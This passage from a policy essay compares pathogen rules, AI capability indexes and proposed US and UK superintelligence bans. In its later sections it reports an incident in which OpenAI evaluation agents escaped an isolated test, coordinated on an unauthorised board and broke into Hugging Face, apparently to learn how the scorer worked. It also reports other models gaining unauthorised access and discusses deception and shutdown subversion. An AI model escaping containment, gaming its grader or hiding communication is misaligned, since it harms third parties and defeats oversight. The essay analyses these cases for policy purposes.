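| 2014 | Pause in federal funding | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More severe disease, or easier spread through the air, in mammals |
| 2017 | P3CO framework | Any pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent | Greater transmissibility or virulence |
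| 2024 | Replacement policy | Over 100 listed agents, plus any likely to spread uncontrollably and cause at least moderate disease | Nine outcomes for the listed agents; enhanced pandemic potential for the rest |
| 2025 | Executive order | Any pathogen or toxin | The seven outcomes of 2012, if they could have significant consequences for society |

The 2014 pause applied to a list of named viruses, so it could not cover one that nobody had thought of. The 2017 Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework described a kind of pathogen instead. Its definition uses the word "likely" four times, and each use requires a judgment about how a microbe would behave among people.

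A 2022 dispute at Boston University showed how awkward those judgments can be. Researchers gave the original Covid virus the spike protein of the milder Omicron variant and infected mice with the hybrid. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, rebuked the university for not asking permission. The Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) points out that the hybrid was less lethal than the original strain. But it was much more lethal in these mice than Omicron, which killed none of them. Whether the virus had gained function depended on which parent strain was used for comparison, and the outcome did not settle whether the researchers should have asked beforehand.

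Covid fitted the 2017 definition badly because it caused a global disaster with a low fatality rate. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that a federal advisory board wanted reviews to cover less deadly pathogens too, and the 2024 policy lowered the threshold to moderate disease. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explained that the policy also replaced "gain of function" with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" because the older term was vague. The new rules covered more studies than the old ones but fewer than an earlier proposal would have, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, before the government had fully implemented the new rules.

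### The forty suspended projects

Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". His order kept the seven outcomes from 2012 but dropped the list of 15 pathogens and toxins, which had limited the outcomes' application to a small, specialised group of laboratories. Only the condition about significant consequences for society still narrowed the definition.

In July 2025 the NIH suspended 40 projects. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, about half the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some antibody studies had no direct connection with a pathogen.

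The officials who suspended the tuberculosis work had some basis in the text. Making a bacterium resistant to a useful drug is one of the seven outcomes, and scientists who study resistance may do that. The disagreement is over whether the result could seriously harm society, which the list of outcomes does not settle. Godbold and colleagues cite reports that both NIH-funded researchers and the NIH's own policy office had difficulty applying the criteria uniformly. They had a milder form of the same difficulty in their own survey, where they first classed 39 experimental papers outside drug resistance as apparently dangerous and kept 15 after closer examination.

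The White House asked for a new policy on gain-of-function research within 120 days, but took almost 15 months to publish it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sorts experiments by how probable a dangerous outcome is. It forbids federal funding for research that seeks or achieves one of seven listed outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, where the consequences could be serious. Research that only has the potential to achieve one needs a review. Experts must expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", so the policy does not cover an experiment if they think the outcome is possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define any of these probabilities numerically.

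Scientists must first state in writing whether their proposal meets either definition, and their institution must certify the answer. The funding agency checks it and sends proposals that may meet one to a single independent board, which normally makes a recommendation within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that work is not covered. If an approved experiment unexpectedly produces a forbidden result, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise the result can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding.

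The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, as saying that the policy's implementation could range from "too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would impede work on infectious disease (ASM, 2026). In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the board's discretion because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do. He is right about lists, as the Novichok agents showed in chemistry. But a scientist deciding whether to apply for a grant needs to know how the board will use its discretion, and the board did not yet exist when the policy came out.

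RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) asks agencies to adopt objective criteria for applying the definition. That would make decisions more consistent, but agencies would still have to make the forecast, because biologists do not know enough to calculate the answer. Godbold and colleagues note that a new coronavirus's genome does not currently show whether the virus could cause a pandemic.

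### Measuring an input and predicting a result

Inspectors could no longer verify Iran's stockpile once they lost access to it. The NIH had the grant applications and the power to stop the funding, but its officials still could not settle which experiments the rule covered. Better access would solve most of the problem in Iran but would have helped the NIH very little.

On paper, the gain-of-function definition follows the danger more closely than an enrichment limit does. It can cover a virus that nobody has made yet and exempt a harmless experiment on a frightening organism. An enrichment limit ignores purpose, so it treats fuel for a research reactor like a step towards a bomb. But the suspended tuberculosis projects suggest that a definition based on danger may track it poorly when officials have to apply it quickly. The physics of uranium also does not change, so material enriched to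 20% is as far from weapons grade today as it was in 1980, and an old threshold still gives roughly the same warning.

A compute threshold for AI would resemble the uranium line, and the draft treaty that treats training compute as the counterpart of enriched uranium relies on this. The resemblance holds only if a given amount of compute keeps producing roughly the same ability. Capability tests, such as those behind OpenAI's risk thresholds, are closer to the gain-of-function rules, although testers at least have a finished model to examine.

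The American approach to pathogens would also be weak against AI companies, because its rules are mostly conditions on federal grants. According to the 2026 policy itself, stopping privately funded work would take new legislation. A university laboratory that loses its grants may have to close, but the companies training frontier models raise their money from investors and customers, so a ban on superintelligence would have to forbid the work directly.

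## From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra: is there a break in the series?

Nobody has an instrument that measures the ability of an AI model the way inspectors can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample. The closest substitute is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many separate tests. A natural line between frontier AI and superintelligence might be visible in the scores of the best models since 2023, for example as a sudden jump. The index shows one clear jump, in late 2024, but the models behind it were ordinary commercial products.

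### One score from many tests

AI researchers usually measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark is a poor long-term measure of progress. Early models score close to zero on a hard one, and once later models score close to 100%, it no longer shows which is better. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so a model does not have to be tested on every benchmark.

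In a common form of the method, a model with ability C has an expected score of

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and every extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra may have few informative tests in common, but a chain of models between them connects the two.

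The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales the other scores from those two. The scores are therefore unrelated to human IQ, and neither anchor marks the level of human ability.

### The record-holders

The table lists each model that set a new record from GPT-4 onwards. The scores up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI's data on the frontier trend, and the last two come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch revises its scores slightly as new results come in. It has also put GPT-4 at 125.8, and it gave Astra 167 in September 2026 before lowering it to 166.

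| Release | Model | ECI | Gain on the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 |
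| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 |
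| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | about 1 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | about 2 |

The largest single step is the 6.6 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini, and o1 added another 6.0 three months later. OpenAI trained o1-mini and o1, its first reasoning models, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so the step to o1-mini could have been as small as 3 points. The step from o1-mini to o1 is more certain because their intervals do not overlap.

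Progress has also been faster since then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Epoch's later data show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The jump itself does not explain the faster pace, because the record also rose at nearly 14 points a year between o1 and Astra.

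So the series has a break, but it marks a change in training method. A legislator who treated the first big jump as the start of superintelligence would have banned o1. All 13 later models in the table, and many cheaper ones, have since surpassed it.

By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had moved to the top of the ECI (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, five points above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). Less than three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Sol matched it at about 15% of the cost per task.

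A high score does not mean that a model can do a person's job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65%. When Hong repeated the exercise with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. The index may therefore make frontier models look closer to superintelligence than they are.

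### Sudden rises on single tests

Progress on individual benchmarks has been much less gradual. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. When the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, the neutral software that connects a model to the puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra reached 99.9% on a different harness that rival developers could not use, so the lower figure is the fair comparison. The foundation's president still called the model "a meaningful step change".

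The formula behind the ECI allows for leaps like this. On a benchmark with a steep curve, a model well below the difficulty level scores almost nothing, and a few more points of ability take it through the middle of the range. Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155 and scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5, with an ECI of 162, scored 30% in July, and Astra followed with an ECI of 166. From Opus 4.6 to Astra, the ECI rose by 11 points while the ARC-AGI-3 score rose more than a hundredfold.

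Researchers argued over such leaps in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of the paper's examples, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on simple arithmetic, but the version with 13 billion parameters (weights) did markedly better.

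Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often produces the jump. If a model earns credit for a ten-digit answer only when every digit is right, and it gets each digit right independently with probability p, its chance of earning credit is p^10. That chance is 3% when p is 0.7, 11% at 0.8, 35% at 0.9 and 60% at 0.95, so steady improvement per digit looks like a sudden jump. When the researchers gave partial credit for the same arithmetic, the models' scores improved smoothly. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of benchmarks appeared under two scoring rules.

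The reply explained many of the jumps, but it did not show or claim that every ability arrives gradually. Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains. A scoring rule that gives partial credit is of limited help to a regulator if researchers find it only after the jump.

### How a steady average can hide a threshold

All-or-nothing scoring suits some dangers. Suppose a cyberattack has twenty steps that must all succeed, with no retries. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack in 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes 82%. A defender who tracked only the success rate per step would see a modest improvement, even though the attack had gone from usually failing to usually succeeding.

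An average over many benchmarks can hide even more, because a model may need only one dangerous skill to be a threat. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A ban triggered at a fixed ECI score would treat two models with the same score as equally dangerous, even if only one could run the attack.

OpenAI has published a recent example of abilities appearing abruptly while an underlying measure changed by small amounts. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for tracking how well a model, after pre-training, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and OpenAI calculates it on company code that it kept out of training.

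GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it considers transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. If the scores use natural logarithms, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right token rose from 40% to 47%. Pachocki concedes that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

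The scores do not prove that better prediction caused the mathematical results. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that many other things were improving at the same time, and that the measure leaves out post-training. By this measure, models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a lot by GPT-6.2. The biggest jump on the ECI came with o1, which was released during that flat stretch, so the break falls in 2024 on the ECI and in 2026 on OpenAI's measure. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data.

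### How OpenAI describes the approach

OpenAI's leaders mostly expect to reach superintelligence without a clear break. Heath reported that Sam Altman, its chief executive, told a conference in December 2024 that there would be "a long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that daily life went on much as before after computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a person in conversation. Fortune (2026) contrasts Altman's view with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's, who expects an unmistakable break when machine intelligence overtakes humanity.

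If Altman is right, developers may not recognise the boundary when they cross it. At Astra's launch, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, guessed that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman described the company's models as "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities".

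On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety measures and human abilities improve. OpenAI would base them on perplexity and other tests, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

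A ban would stop developers before they reached superintelligence, whereas OpenAI's proposed limits would govern how far they went beyond human ability. The proposal gave no number, and Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. Perplexity would be an odd way to compare models with people, because Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predict the next token better than people do.

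These descriptions are weak evidence about the technology, because a company that sells frontier models benefits if regulators believe there is no obvious place to stop, and also if customers believe it has reached AGI. The descriptions are better evidence that OpenAI plans to keep improving its general models.

### The same model earns the money

Those general models are also what the companies sell. Axios reported on 29 September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The company's finance chief had put it at over $20 billion for 2025. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. These are unaudited run rates, which project a recent period's revenue over a full year, so they only approximate the size of each business.

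On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advertises help with online forms, customer records and calendars, and also states that the model meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Paying subscribers get Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. The safeguards restrict what customers can get from the model but do not remove its underlying ability.

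The overlap is hard to avoid because useful and dangerous tasks draw on the same skills. A model that repairs software has to find its flaws, as an intruder does. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, chose eleven fields in which they think frontier models are most valuable, including cybersecurity, biology, recursive self-improvement, law and finance. A company would therefore have commercial reasons to pursue some of the most worrying abilities even if it had no interest in superintelligence. It could develop them by improving its main product, without a separate project for inspectors to find.

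### The case that superintelligence is separate

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that superintelligence can be banned without banning useful AI. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he accepts that AI in general is vital for defence, science and the economy, but calls superintelligence "something else entirely": swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. He opposes merely slowing AI down because he thinks a slower route to superintelligence would end in the same danger. ControlAI's draft American bill would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development.

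His argument does not require a break in the ECI. Systems that differ only by degrees can still affect people differently, just as reactor fuel and bomb material contain the same isotope in different concentrations. Businesses also want systems that follow instructions, so no customer needs one that nobody can control. A hospital designing a drug needs an answer about a molecule, and a system that could also overpower governments would be no more useful to it.

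But companies already sell some of what Miotti describes, including swarms and autonomy. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic advertised Fable 5.2 with an experiment in which the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system. Loss of control is not an advertised feature, but officials cannot easily test for it before it happens.

Separability would look more plausible if narrow systems, each built for one kind of task, provided most of AI's value. Legislators could then ban highly general systems while keeping most of that value. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't settle whether narrow systems could do this, because a bank may pay for a general model and use it only to summarise contracts. Data on spending by task would be better evidence, especially if it showed how often a narrow system could do the same work as cheaply.

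Robotics provides some evidence against separability. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-arm robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. It beat most, but not all, of the AI systems built specifically to control robots. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's skills extended to tasks it had never explicitly trained on. This is one simulated test, but if general models keep overtaking specialised ones, a ban on general models will mean giving up more.

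A ceiling on general ability might separate the two better than a ban on generality. Kan and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks, and Anthropic recommends the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most work. Many customers would therefore lose little at first if development stopped at today's level. But Kan and colleagues expect AI's impact to become more concentrated in particular fields, so the losses could be large where the strongest models matter most. Customers' idea of an ordinary model also changes quickly. Opus 5.5 at its top setting scores 59 on Artificial Analysis' index, above GPT-6 Astra, so a ceiling at Astra's level would already exclude it.

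## Two bills that define superintelligence by what it could do

Two bills, one in the United States and one in Britain, would ban superintelligence. Both classify AI systems by what they could do, judged against human ability or the power of governments, rather than by a benchmark score. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel is sponsoring the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Miotti's group ControlAI drafted.

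### Two versions of the American definition

The American sponsors narrowed their definition in the twenty days between the announcement and the bill. In their first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualified as superintelligence if it could either perform as well as people or disempower them. The release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate reprinted, keeps both criteria but rewords each.

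| Element | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | "Match or exceed" | "Exceeds" |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to qualify | Included | Not mentioned |
| Threat to the US government | Overthrowing or undermining it | Overthrowing it |

The change from matching people to exceeding them matters most for products already on sale. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill. If Astra was AGI, as Brockman suggested it might be, the first definition would arguably have outlawed it. The later wording would not cover a system that only equals people.

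In their descriptions, the sponsors do not specify which people they mean. An average adult cannot translate Finnish, prove a theorem in topology or draft a merger agreement, so a frontier model probably already exceeds the average adult in most academic and professional domains. It does not exceed the best specialists in most of those domains, and in Hong's tests even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard that Epoch sets for its own staff. A court could find that most frontier models are illegal or that none are, depending on the comparison group it uses.

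Breadth is just as hard to define. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill's text as covering systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, but counting domains can give a different result from counting tasks. Suppose officials listed 100 tasks in ten domains, and 55 of the tasks were in software and mathematics because those are the easiest to grade. A system that beat people at only those 55 tasks would exceed them at most tasks but in just two of the ten domains.

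The sponsors created a possible loophole when they removed the reference to easy modification. If a definition covers only what the finished product does, a company that sells one model with different safeguards, as Anthropic does, might keep a forbidden ability in the weights and argue that the version on sale does not show it. The earlier wording would have ruled out that argument, but it would also have made the definition somewhat less certain, since nobody knows in advance how much a skilled outsider can get out of a model with a few weeks of post-training.

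Dropping "undermining" was a clearer improvement. A cheap program that spreads false rumours about election officials might undermine the government, and it would have been odd to give that program the same legal status as one that could overthrow the government.

### The pause, the precursors and the penalties

Besides the permanent ban, the American bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, defined, according to Stan, as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

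Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would stop every leading company from training a successor to its main model, whatever the company meant to build. The definition of superintelligence would therefore matter little to those companies until the pause ended and they applied to train something stronger. An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and let a cabinet secretary propose a new definition by rule.

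The bill also lists warning traits, or "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

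Accounts of the bill differ on what should happen to a system with one of these traits. Casar described a ban. The earlier announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also listed systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would prohibit. But in Stan's account of the official summary, the ability to change its own functions is a warning sign, and in the release of 23 September, the new department supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities. An official who sees a warning sign can order an inspection and let the company carry on, whereas under a ban the company may have to withdraw the model.

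That difference is large because, on a literal reading, today's models have at least one of the traits. Any model that can write a convincing lie has the capacity to deceive humans, and a novelist relies on that capacity when asking for help with a murder suspect's false alibi. Safety researchers worry instead about a model's tendency to mislead its own operators without being asked. "Modify its own functions" is also ambiguous. An agent that writes a small program and then uses it has changed what it can do without changing its weights.

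These ambiguities matter because the penalties are severe. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals unconnected with any company, could face fines and up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property. The sponsors also threaten firms with a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

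Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. American law defines an atomic weapon partly by its principal purpose, which is use as a weapon or the development of one. The sponsors could not define superintelligence by its purpose in this way, because a company could build one intending to sell it to hospitals.

### The British definition by power over the state

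ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* proposes similar measures for the UK. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence, monitor and restrict its precursors, and start moving the country towards leading negotiations for an international agreement. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped draft it.

Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by its power to render the authorities ineffective, so nobody has to compare a system with people task by task. A system that was bad at poetry and law could still qualify if it could disable the police and the electricity grid. In theory, this definition tracks danger better than counting the domains in which a system outperforms people. It would also exclude a system that beat every human at science but had no means of resisting the government, although such a system might acquire the means quickly.

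Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a lawmaker who argued for the ban by describing superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", under no one's command and able to seize critical infrastructure. A definition based on a system's power would also cover one that obeyed its owner perfectly, if the owner could use it to overpower the state. That is probably an advantage, since a government has good reason to fear both kinds of system.

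A drafter who takes this approach has to decide how many authorities must fail, and for how long. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a crude program that locked up files and had no intelligence, disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England and left several public bodies unable to do much of their work for days. A low threshold would cover such software, while a threshold set at the collapse of the state would leave officials to guess whether a given model could cause that.

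A model's power also depends on the defences it faces. It needs more skill to disable hospital and ministry computers that are kept up to date than ones that are neglected. The same weights could therefore become legal or illegal without any change by the developer. By contrast, the enrichment of a uranium sample and the way someone created an embryo do not depend on the country's defences.

Sobel's bill was due to have its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, in the House of Commons on Friday 13 November 2026. The Commons usually considers bills from individual MPs on Fridays. Few of these become law without the government's help, because they get little time and opponents can easily use it up.

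### The Hugging Face breach under both texts

An incident in July 2026 shows how the definitions might work. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it believed to be isolated when a swarm of AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

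The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the system had also accessed four other publicly available services. Sanders's office cited the incident as a reason for the bill and quoted some of the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective".

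The breach would not make these agents superintelligent under the American bill's comparison with humans, because they showed great skill at intrusion and some at coordination, which is far from most domains. A prosecutor would have to rely mainly on other evidence about the same models, such as their benchmark scores.

The test of whether a system could disempower humanity gives a less certain answer. Seven hundred agents broke into one company and a handful of services over about three days, which nobody would call disempowerment. But the bill's test is what a system is capable of, and an attack aimed at a scoring program does not establish what the same agents could do with a larger target, more chips and several months. An expert witness for the government could say that the swarm was a small version of a system that could disempower humanity, one for OpenAI could point out that it had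 reached only a few targets, and neither could prove the other wrong.

No single agent did all of this, so a prosecutor might have to treat the whole swarm as the "system". Bostrom's definition left open whether a group could count as one. OpenAI created the swarm when it launched an evaluation, long after it had finished the training run that regulators would probably have inspected. If a group of agents can meet the legal definition together, the crime could begin during a routine test, without any manager knowing that the agents had made contact.

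The models fit much better as precursors. The sponsors name unauthorised cyberattacks as a capability that the department should require to be removed, and these agents carried one out. The secret message board might also count as deceiving humans, though hiding a conversation is different from telling a lie. Getting past network restrictions is not quite the same as resisting a shutdown, and the incident gave no evidence about weapons design or changes to the models' own weights.

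Models already on the market have similar abilities. MeriTalk also reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and that a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test. Casar's description implies that if the American bill bans every system with a precursor trait, companies would have to withdraw much of what they now sell or remove the ability, but that they could keep selling if the bill only requires monitoring.

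The agents more clearly fell short of the British test, because they did not render any public authority ineffective. Sobel's provisions on precursors would be the relevant part, because a government monitoring dangerous models would want to know about this one. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until a week after it ended, so officials who relied on the company to report precursors would have heard about them late.

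Neither country's main ban would have stopped the breach. The American pause could have if it had taken effect before OpenAI trained the models. A rule about how developers isolate their tests could have too, because part of the failure lay in the test environment, which a definition based on a model's abilities does not cover.

### Whether a ban can wait for the outcome

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, objected in a LessWrong post that officials cannot enforce a ban on whatever causes extinction until it is too late. Both bills avoid the most literal form of her objection because they cover systems that *could* disempower people or defeat the authorities, and a system can have that power before anyone uses it.

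Nobody can test a model's ability to disempower humanity the way engineers test how a car behaves in a crash, by wrecking a few. Evaluators can only test parts of that ability, such as hacking, persuasion or continuing to run on stolen computers, and then estimate what a model could do with all of them while people tried to stop it. The result is a forecast, much like the judgment of "substantial risk" in the American rules on pathogens.

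Hernandez would rather have legislators ban specific abilities that could lead to the disaster. Her illustrative examples are autonomous replication (a system copying itself to other computers without help), acquiring resources on a large scale, and systematic deception. The American list of precursors resembles this approach. Banning specific abilities is an improvement because a tester can put a model in a sealed environment and see whether it copies itself. But "deceive humans" does not set a measurable threshold the way a number of kilograms does. Somebody would still have to decide how often a model must deceive, whom it must deceive, and about what, before the ban applies.

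One reader replied to Hernandez that many proposed bans already use inputs, such as a limit on how many top-end chips anyone may own without supervision. She agreed that her claim was too broad and said she had meant the way campaigners talk. A second reader defended the campaigners by citing the 1994 US assault weapons ban, which had a short popular name, although the statute itself listed particular guns and features and covered magazines holding more than ten rounds. Hernandez agreed that she wanted somebody to do this kind of work, and objected only to campaigners who have nothing more specific to offer when a legislator asks.

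Another reader drew the opposite lesson from the same law. Many of the features it listed were largely cosmetic, while some traditional hunting rifles that stayed legal fired more powerful ammunition. The law's definition was precise but did not match how dangerous the guns were very well. In this reader's view, humanity's best hope is that American and Chinese leaders come to fear superintelligence the way Cold War leaders feared nuclear war, and a long list of technical features would contribute little.

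Another reader supported a deliberately overbroad definition. Legislators would permit systems that are obviously safe, forbid the rest, and loosen the rule as scientists learned more. The reader added that waiting for an accurate definition is also risky, since the companies that oppose a ban may grow more powerful in the meantime. Starting with a broad definition is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, and it resembles Britain's rule on permitted embryos. Its weakness is that the rule stays strict until somebody loosens it. Britain has kept its 14-day limit on embryo research for 35 years, and AI companies would object to waiting that long.

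Legislators can also leave a threshold vague on purpose, so that companies unsure where it lies have a reason to stay well short of it. Tax law, which Hernandez used to argue for precise thresholds, offers some support for this approach. Since 2013 Britain has had a general anti-abuse rule, which applies to tax arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Because the rule sets no figure, an adviser cannot design a scheme to fall one pound below it. The comparison is limited, though, because the rule supplements thousands of pages of precise tax law and carries financial penalties rather than prison sentences.

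Vagueness also deters some executives more than others. A cautious executive would stop well short of anything the law might prohibit, while one who thinks superintelligence is decades away would assume the ban was not yet relevant and carry on. If the danger is real, the law most needs to stop the second executive.

### How American courts treat vague crimes

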